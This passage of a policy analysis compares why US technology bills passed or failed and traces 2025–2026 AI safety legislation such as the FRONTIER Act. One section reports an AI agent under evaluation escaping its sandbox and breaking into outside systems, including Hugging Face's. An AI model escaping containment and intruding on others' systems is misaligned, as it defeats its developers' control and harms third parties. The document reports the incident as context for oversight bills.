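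In mid-January 2012 Smith said he would remove the site-blocking provision, and PIPA's sponsor, Patrick Leahy, offered to delay it for further study. Neither concession ended the opposition. On January 18 Wikipedia replaced its English pages with a protest message for 24 hours, and Google blacked out its logo and gathered about seven million signatures. Within roughly a day, the number of members of Congress publicly opposing the bills rose from 31 to 101. Two days after the protest Reid cancelled the Senate vote, and neither bill came back.

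Users helped defeat the bills Hollywood wanted, but companies with enormous audiences told them what to say and whom to call. The entertainment industry also had the harder job, because it needed Congress to act, while its opponents needed only delay. The split between industries didn't help the sponsors much, because the companies that supported the bills were not the ones that would have had to obey them.

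### Sex trafficking

Congress did pass a bill that narrowed websites' legal protection under Section 230. Backpage, a classified ad site, carried most of the country's online ads for commercial sex. Girls whom traffickers had sold through those ads sued the company, but in 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected it. In January 2017 Senate investigators reported that Backpage had edited ads to remove words suggesting that the person for sale was a child. Mothers of trafficked girls testified to Congress and appeared in a documentary.

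In August 2017 Senators Rob Portman and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), which would allow victims and state prosecutors to take legal action against websites that helped traffickers. The Internet Association, which then represented Google, Facebook, Amazon and others, warned of frivolous lawsuits against honest companies. Companies that made their money in other ways, including Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, endorsed the bill.

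The association changed sides on November 3, after the sponsors had rewritten two parts of the bill. A website would now be liable only if it knew it was assisting trafficking, and state prosecutors could bring cases only over conduct that was also a federal crime. It is hard to tell how much the new wording influenced the decision. That same week, lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter had faced hostile hearings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the companies had good reason to avoid looking like defenders of Backpage.

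The House had its own bill, FOSTA, which created a new crime but did less for victims who wanted to sue. In February 2018 the House voted 308 to 107 to add the Senate's language and then passed the combined bill 388 to 25. The Senate accepted it 97 to 2, with Wyden and Rand Paul voting no, and Donald Trump signed it on April 11.

Five days earlier, the FBI had seized Backpage under laws that already existed. By 2021 federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once, according to the Government Accountability Office. Some sites removed sections where sex workers had advertised and screened clients, and many of these workers said this put them in more danger. The large internet companies had accepted a law aimed mainly at others, and it had little effect on their business.

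### Children's safety

The Kids Online Safety Act has more support than any other bill that seriously threatens the largest platforms, but it is still not law. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, first introduced it in 2022. Its main provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders and compulsive use, when they design features such as endless scrolling and notifications.

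Companies disagreed about the bill from early on. Snap and X backed it, while the heads of Meta and TikTok told senators that they disagreed with parts of it, according to *US Senate passes major online child safety reforms, House fate unclear* (Warburton and Godoy, 2024). Civil liberties groups worried that state attorneys general would use the duty to suppress posts about abortion or gay and transgender people. In response, the sponsors limited the attorneys general's power to enforce it. On July 30, 2024, the Senate passed the bill together with a children's privacy bill by 91 to 3, with Wyden, Paul and Mike Lee voting no (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2024).

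The House never voted on the child safety bill. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* describes how Amazon, Google and Meta used their connections to Republican leaders, especially Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Several of his former aides had become technology lobbyists, and the three companies' political action committees had raised $198,000 for him since 2011. That is about $15,000 a year, too little to explain much about a politician of his rank. The arguments may have mattered more. Opponents of a bill, unlike its supporters, can win with incompatible arguments. Conservative members received a memo saying that platforms would censor anti-abortion material, while liberals had been hearing that the bill would silence gay teenagers.

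The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version of the Kids Online Safety Act in September 2024. In December, X helped rewrite the text. *Now Is the Time for Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credited the rewrite with giving the bill new momentum. Parents whose children had died came to Washington hoping that leaders would add it to the year-end spending bill. The Washington Times (2024) reported that one mother was on her fourteenth visit and that neither House Majority Leader Steve Scalise nor Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to see her. Johnson opposed moving the bill that year, and it lapsed.

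In the next Congress the House split along party lines. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), Republicans wanted a single national standard, and many Democrats objected that it would override stronger state laws. Privacy bills have stalled over the same dispute. In March 2026 Energy and Commerce approved the KIDS Act package by 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed. The committee's leaders then negotiated a new text covering 14 proposals, which left states free to pass stronger laws. On June 29 the House passed it 267 to 117 under suspension of the rules, only 11 votes more than the required two-thirds.

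The new text had no duty of care. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" that address certain harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). A platform might meet that standard with a sensible written procedure, whereas a duty of care would invite a court to ask whether the product itself was safe. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, welcomed the omission of a duty of care. Blackburn called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it, Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reports.

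Meta offered to drop its opposition to the bill in exchange for immunity for online companies from state-law claims over harm to children, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Meta lobbies US Congress for protection from child-harm lawsuits*. Reuters had obtained the proposed language, and Meta faced thousands of such claims at the time. Blackburn's office said it "would never consider" the idea. Meta dropped its opposition in June anyway, after news that the White House might combine the bill with two measures Meta wanted, limits on state AI laws and a bill making app stores check ages. *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* (2026), by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, lists Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest among the other supporters. The group opposes the bill and treats this list as evidence that the bill would do companies little harm. But companies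 often support a bill they expect to pass so that they have a say in the wording.

On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the stronger version by voice vote. It had 75 cosponsors, 15 more than the votes needed to end a filibuster. On September 30 Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent and Rand Paul objected, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. As with Tom Coburn's hold on the genetic discrimination bill, supporters probably had the votes to overcome the objection but would have needed days of floor time. This time the majority leader, who controls the schedule, backs the bill. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate's version. By early December neither chamber had accepted the other's text. Unless leaders add one of the bills to a year-end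 package, both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

States have made more progress than Congress. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to about $17 billion with a large group of them. It restricts how minors use Facebook and Instagram, but a court still has to approve it.

### Intimate images

The Take It Down Act passed without opposition from the technology industry, which makes it a useful comparison with the children's safety bill. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in 2024. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

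The best-known advocate of the Take It Down Act was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who was 14 when a classmate used AI to turn her photographs into fake nudes. Senator Ted Cruz said that Snapchat had left the images up for months and removed them only after he intervened. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok all supported the bill. Digital rights groups opposed the removal rule, because someone could use a false request to take down a lawful post, and a company with 48 hours to decide would usually delete the post without checking the request.

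The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in December 2024. Negotiators added it to that month's spending deal, which collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it for unrelated reasons. The Senate passed the bill again in February 2025. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and on April 28 the House approved it 409 to 2 with its text largely intact. Trump signed it on May 19. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, and the law became fully enforceable in the first half of 2026, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026).

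The companies had little to fear from the law because they already ran a similar system for copyright complaints, most of them already banned these images, and it did not affect how they designed or sold their products. The children's safety bill has equally sympathetic victims, but it would let a regulator question the features that keep people scrolling, which advertising revenue depends on.

### TikTok

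The TikTok law is the only one of the six that Congress enacted while its target company was still fighting it. On March 5, 2024, members of the House select committee on China introduced a bill to make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, sell the app or lose access to American app stores and web hosting. They argued that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill two days later, 50 to 0, and the House passed it on March 13, 352 to 65.

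In 2024 TikTok copied the tactic that had defeated SOPA in 2012. It showed its users a message telling them to call Congress, and so many did that some congressional offices switched off their phones. Some of the callers were children. The callers in 2012 had seemed to be defending the internet, but several members said the TikTok calls had persuaded them that the app was as powerful as its critics claimed.

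The Senate moved more slowly than the House. Maria Cantwell, who chaired its Commerce Committee, wanted more time for a sale, so House leaders extended the deadline from about six months to nine, with a possible further 90 days. They then added the bill to a $95 billion foreign aid package, mostly for Ukraine and Israel. Senators who supported Ukraine were unwilling to delay military aid over the TikTok measure. The House approved the part containing that measure 360 to 58 on April 20, and the Senate passed the whole package 79 to 18 three days later. Joe Biden signed the law on April 24, 50 days after the bill's introduction.

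Those seven weeks followed years of preparation. Trump had tried to ban TikTok by executive order in 2020, federal officials had negotiated at length with ByteDance over security, and Congress had barred the app from government devices in 2022. Members had also received classified briefings. Other technology companies had no reason to defend TikTok, because they competed with it for advertising.

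The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law without dissent on January 17, 2025, and the app was unavailable in the United States for several hours that weekend. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving it risked fines of $5,000 per user. On his first day back in office, Trump, who had changed his mind about the app, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then renewed the delay several times, although the law allowed only one extension, and only if a sale was well advanced. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a joint venture with Oracle and other investors, keeping 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit. No company paid a fine, and some members of Congress doubted that the deal ended ByteDance's influence over the app's recommendations.

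A president could just as easily decline to enforce an AI audit law, especially if the regulator were part of the Commerce Department, as it would be under the FRONTIER Act.

### What 98 ordinary lobbying fights add

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided the problem of famous cases by picking lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports and asking each one which issue he or she had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues for four years, beginning between 1999 and 2002.

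Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four. When it did change, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Policy usually stayed the same even though the groups seeking change outnumbered those defending the status quo and did more to meet legislators and rally their members. Most of the issues were already years old when the study began, and lobbyists were still working on nearly all of them two years later.

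Money predicted little about which side won. The study's ten measures of each side's resources, including lobbyists, lobbying expenditure, campaign donations and members, together explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. UNC Endeavors, describing the same finding, reports that the better-funded side won only half the time.

The main reason is that rich groups tend to face other rich groups. On 17 of the 98 issues, organizations from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies were on opposite sides. Companies also share a side with groups that have very little money, as Google did with Wikipedia's volunteers in 2012. Having allies in government, above all the president, helped more. *Partners in Advocacy*, which draws on the same 98 issues, similarly concludes that officials take up a cause because of the overall structure of the conflict,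 and gives little weight to any one group's resources.

Companies may still be powerful. Baumgartner and colleagues write that the lobbying community mainly reflects the interests of elites, so many subjects that poorer people care about never became issues the study could sample. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, and companies that like the current rules benefit from the bias toward keeping them. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the study with political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of the most powerful interest groups do affect which policies Congress adopts. It argues that a few entrenched groups can be influential even if the total money on each side cancels out.

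Opposition from other groups seems to make a large difference to whether business gets its way. *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) found that business was less likely than citizen groups to get what it wanted when somebody opposed it. On the rare issues where nobody else took an interest, business did much better than other unopposed groups. AI safety advocates can therefore do some good by lobbying, even with far smaller budgets. But the evidence predates Facebook, and companies like Meta and Google can now reach most American voters directly.

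The bias toward the status quo helps AI companies block an audit requirement, since Congress will probably do nothing, but it works against them when they want a federal law to override state rules. They then need Congress to act, and face the same poor odds as safety advocates. Meta was in this position in 2026, which may be why it was willing to trade.

### When opposition fails

Four circumstances recur in accounts of technology laws that passed: divided companies, a bill with a single main target, a threat to national security, and victims the public could see. The failures in the table show that none of the four is enough alone.

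| Measure | Companies divided | Single main target | Security threat | Identifiable victims | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act | Slightly | No | Yes | No | No |
| SOPA and PIPA | Yes | No | No | Mainly companies | No |
| FOSTA-SESTA | Yes | Backpage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| TikTok divestiture | Rivals stayed out | TikTok | Yes | No | Yes |
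| Take It Down Act | Little opposition | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Targeting a single company looks like the best predictor of passage, since both measures that did so became law. With only two cases this could easily be luck, but there is good reason to expect it, because a company on its own has no trade association to share the blame and its competitors may quietly welcome the bill. The small number of frontier developers should help an AI safety bill, because its requirements would not apply to most businesses. But the bill would still bind several of the world's richest companies, and the Chamber might oppose it as a precedent, as it did with voluntary cybersecurity standards.

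A split among companies helps a bill only if some of those that would have to comply support it. Snap and X gave senators evidence that the children's safety bill was workable. The film studios couldn't do the same for SOPA because it would have required nothing of them. AI developers have disagreed in public about regulation, and a developer that already pays for outside testing would lose little if its competitors had to do the same. Members of Congress may discount such support for that reason, and suspect the developer of trying to burden smaller rivals.

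The threat to security mattered most when it came from a named foreign government. Senators in 2012 heard about unspecified attackers and were asked to put the burden on American power companies, whereas in 2024 they heard about China and the burden was on a Chinese owner. An AI safety bill could attract votes by stressing the risk that foreign spies steal powerful models or that terrorists misuse them. But such a bill might require better security for the models without requiring audits of how they behave.

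Victims helped most when they could explain in a sentence what had happened to them and what the law would do about it. Berry could do this, and so could the mothers of girls trafficked on Backpage. The parents behind the Kids Online Safety Act have an equally terrible story, but the bill's remedy is harder to describe, and opponents have spent four years arguing over what it would mean in practice. An audit bill has neither such witnesses nor a simple remedy. People harmed by chatbots could speak for an AI bill, but they would be arguing for rules on chatbots, and Congress could satisfy them without addressing catastrophic risk.

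The cost of the duty probably explains as much as any of these four circumstances. Companies accepted a duty to remove reported images, and liability for knowingly helping traffickers, because they could roughly estimate the cost of each. They fought security standards that an agency might tighten later, and a duty of care that a court might apply to any feature. A requirement to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk is closer to the ones they fought. A sponsor could make the cost more predictable by listing the tests a developer must run, but the list might soon be out of date.

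A bill that copied the TikTok law but targeted one American AI company would be more vulnerable in court. The Constitution bars bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or company without a trial, and TikTok argued that Congress had passed one. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim, partly because TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, could avoid the ban by selling the app. An American developer with no foreign owner to replace would have a stronger case.

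## What happened to the AI safety bills of 2025 and 2026?

By early December 2026 neither the House nor the Senate had held a recorded vote on an AI safety bill, so nobody knows how many members would have supported one. Two efforts got further than the rest. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan was rewriting it by the end of November. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, spent September negotiating a bill but did not agree on a text.

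### Two bills from the same two senators

In 2025 Congress argued more about blocking state AI laws than about writing federal safety rules. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have created a testing programme in the Department of Energy and barred companies from releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. Violators would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where neither sponsor had a seat, and got no further.

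A month later the same two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would stop companies from offering minors AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. It would also require companies to check users' ages and chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots had testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that autumn. The GUARD Act includes criminal penalties, so it went to the Judiciary Committee, on which both Hawley and Blumenthal sit. The committee approved it 22 to 0.

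That vote cleared the GUARD Act for the Senate calendar, where it faced the same obstacles as the Kids Online Safety Act. It had still gone further than any AI safety bill. The two Hawley–Blumenthal bills are useful to compare because they had the same sponsors and appeared within weeks of each other. But the GUARD Act had grieving parents supporting it and a committee on which its sponsors could press for a vote, while the other bill had neither. It is impossible to tell from one pair of bills which difference mattered more.

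### The Great American AI Act comes apart

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine some frontier models before release. According to *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, the order gave the government 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The order also expressly rejected mandatory licensing and preclearance (a requirement to get the government's permission before releasing a model).

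Two days later Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which contained mandatory rules. They released it as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Besides safety rules for the largest developers, the 269 pages covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programmes. The sponsors later broke it up because it covered so much.

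The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills at one meeting on June 25, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Saxena counted eleven and dated them to July. The eleventh is probably the Utilize Standards for All Act, on American participation in international AI standards. The committee approved that bill in July along with bills on other subjects, according to its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation*.

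Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act is the most important of the ten bills for safety. It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, into law and authorize money for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) explains. A commerce secretary could now reorganize or close the office without asking Congress. The committee's members agreed on this bill with little trouble, and House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that they adopted amendments from both parties by voice vote.

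The others include the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, the NSF AI Education Act, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act and a bill on measuring data centers' energy use. Judging by their bill numbers, members had introduced five of the ten before the draft came out, and at least one dates from 2025. So part of the package was older bills that already had sponsors and supporters on the committee. This probably helped them get through committee in June, but it also makes the eleven approvals weak evidence of support for safety rules, which were in the part that went to Energy and Commerce.

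### An agent escapes from a test

While Obernolte and Trahan were revising the safety part, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. It broke into several outside systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 and said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of another technology firm, Modal.

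Several bills followed within days. On July 21 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing frontier models before companies deploy them. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, including by cutting off users. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day.

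The dates suggest that the incident publicized these bills more than it prompted them. Warner's bill appeared the same day OpenAI disclosed the incident. The FRONTIER Act followed two days later, but its sponsors had been reworking the text for seven weeks, according to Trahan's press release on Capitol Releases. The escape did give the sponsors a better argument. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor from Indiana, cited it when the bill came out and argued that companies should not be able to keep such incidents to themselves, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

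The Stop Rogue AI Act is more plausibly a product of the incident. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced it on September 9. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on how to track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* also describes a far more drastic plan, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3. Their plan would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence", which they define as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that is capable enough to dominate people.

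### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had six original sponsors, three from each party. It sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The thresholds in the table come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office and cover the preceding three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
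|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to assess the company |

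The annual auditor would check whether a company has followed its own safety plan. A company could pass by following a weak plan, although the government would set minimum requirements for plans. The licensed verifier would judge whether the plan, and everything the company does to carry it out, is good enough. A new under secretary of commerce would license private organizations as verifiers.

In the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and any widely used model would pass easily. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss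 would be $1 billion a year, and a model that millions of people rely on at work might still pass. A regulator who put avoiding disasters above almost any benefit would choose a different test. This test is also hard to apply because nobody has a reliable way to estimate such probabilities.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The risk must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come from a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

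A verifier would report at least every six months to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate. Since companies would choose their own verifiers, a lenient one might attract more business. The bill's main safeguard against this is that a verifier would lose its license if the models it approved turned out to fall short, unless it had spotted the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, which would remove another reason to be strict.

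Companies would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Breaking the reporting, auditing or verification rules would carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, which both the federal government and state attorneys general could sue to collect.

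The bill's strongest provision would let the secretary of commerce order a company to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if the secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order based on a preliminary view would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court in Washington. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

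This differs from the preclearance that the June executive order rejected, since a company would not need permission to release a model and the government would have to act to stop it. The bill would also limit the government by making these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers had a recent reason to value such a limit, because in June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to one of its models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The clause might not prevent a repeat, however, if an official gave a different ground, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

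The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the July escape if the agent's models were above the computing threshold, because it lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. The 72-hour deadline would have started when OpenAI's staff had good reason to believe the escape had happened, which may have been well after Hugging Face noticed an intruder. The secretary probably could not have ordered a suspension, because nothing suggests that the escape came close to killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

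If Congress had passed the bill on the last day of 2026, the rules for licensing verifiers would have been due at the end of June 2027. The largest companies would then have had up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. Their deadline would have fallen in mid-2028 at the earliest, by which time their models would be several generations newer.

### What supporters and critics thought of it

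Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it had flaws. Fathom welcomed it as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor from Virginia, also called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could pass in that Congress and get the president's signature.

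*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, which covered the whole industry and which employers could not make workers sign away. Employees could still report an incident through the channel the bill creates, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it.

Committee jurisdiction is the most likely explanation for this omission, though no sponsor seems to have said so. The FRONTIER Act is an updated version of the draft's commerce provisions. Protecting workers from being fired is a labour matter, and in 2025 a whistleblower bill by Senator Charles Grassley went to the Senate's labour committee. Including those protections would probably have sent the FRONTIER Act to the House's labour committee too. If so, the sponsors avoided that committee by dividing the draft, but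 lost one of its most popular safety provisions.

The other post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. If better training methods made the threshold too high, only Congress could bring it down. The post also criticizes the bill for giving little detail about the office that would implement it. The under secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only enough to pay for the register of developers, so Congress would have to fund the rest of the office's work each year.

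### The House in the autumn

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for the provisions within its authority, to the Science Committee. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of early September. The House then had one week left before its break for the midterm elections, which began after the week of September 14.

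On September 13 Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Three days later 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel the break and hold votes on AI safeguards. One of them was Sam Liccardo, whose California district covers much of Silicon Valley. According to Saxena, Liccardo thought disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because both large developers and safety advocates supported them.

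The House did pass one bill about AI that week, the Ratepayer Protection Act. It voted 417 to 3 for the bill on the day the Democrats wrote to Johnson, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would direct state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they require. It would not impose any safety duty on AI developers. Senate Democrats later blocked it in a 57 to 43 vote, three short of the 60 needed.

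Obernolte still hoped that Energy and Commerce would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, after the election. Leaders could then combine it with the Science Committee's bills and hold a floor vote on the package in December. But the election gave Democrats at least 259 House seats from January, and Trahan began changing the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico had reported by December 1 that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. A December vote had become very unlikely.

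Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, whereas the July bill would stop states from adding their own duties on the same subjects. The new version would also require developers to report more safety incidents, and it would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

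Politico's report doesn't establish why Trahan was willing to lose Obernolte as a partner, but the election is an obvious possible explanation. In July, any House bill needed the approval of a Republican committee chair and a Republican Speaker, and Obernolte, who also led the House's task force on AI, was the member best placed to get it. From January, Democrats will choose the chairs and the Speaker, and they will be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. The clause overriding state law was the main thing Obernolte's side had gained from the deal, so it was the natural part for Trahan to reopen.

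She may lose some Democrats too. Scott Peters of California, one of the three original Democratic sponsors, had praised the July version for setting uniform standards instead of "a fifty-state patchwork". A bill with no Republican author will also have a harder time in the Senate, where Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster.

### Three weeks of talks in the Senate

The Senate negotiators started from a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023. They were in a better procedural position than the sponsors of any other AI safety bill. Thune, as majority leader, controlled the floor schedule. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill, and Klobuchar, a senior Democrat on that committee, could bring votes from her party.

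On September 10, senators from both parties seemed close to introducing an AI safety bill, possibly as early as the following week (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). But Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had posted her concerns on X the day before. By September 11, the senators were openly disagreeing about how far the legislation should go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*), although the bill was still the most likely route to any action that year.

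Cantwell's doubts mattered beyond her own vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so a bill needed at least seven Democrats to end a filibuster. Many Democrats look to their party's senior committee member for advice on a technical bill, so Klobuchar would have struggled to find six colleagues if Cantwell was advising them against the bill.

One disputed point was a duty of care like the one in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. Negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Drafts that Politico's sources described would have made companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

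The Commerce Committee had already accepted a duty of care for social media companies, but one for AI is harder to write because engineers do not agree on which precautions would prevent a catastrophe. A company could spend a lot on safety and still not know whether it had complied. Supporters would say this lack of a fixed standard is the duty's main advantage, because a company could not stop once it had completed a checklist.

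The senators also disagreed about whether government employees should do the auditing. Government auditors would not depend on the companies for their fees, but the government would have to recruit people whom those companies pay far more. The FRONTIER Act uses private verifiers, which avoids most of the recruiting problem but creates the problem of keeping the verifiers independent.

Another dispute was over court review of government orders blocking a model's release. New models appear every few months, so a company that waited half a year for a judge would lose most of the model's value even if it won. But if a court could lift an order within days, officials might have to prove a danger they had only begun to investigate. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders is one possible compromise. The fourth dispute was over how far the bill should override state law.

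Cruz meanwhile blocked a different bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board, by objecting to unanimous consent. This doesn't show that he opposed safety rules in general, because unanimous consent lets a bill skip committee, and chairs often object to that whatever they think of the text. Cruz has defended his committee's authority on other occasions. In November, when some Democrats proposed a separate AI committee, he said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense", WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported.

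By September 16 the window for action before the election was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*), though a few senators were still trying. On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By then it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. In November Cruz was talking about finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

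### What stopped the bills

The best-documented cause of the delay, at least in the Senate, is disagreement over substance. Cruz gave this reason at the time, and Klobuchar agreed that the talks had stalled. Republicans had a majority on the Commerce Committee and could have approved a bill without Democrats, but Cruz did not try, presumably because a party-line bill would have failed on the Senate floor. As chair, he had an interest in presenting both parties as responsible for the delay, but the concerns Cantwell raised publicly support his account.

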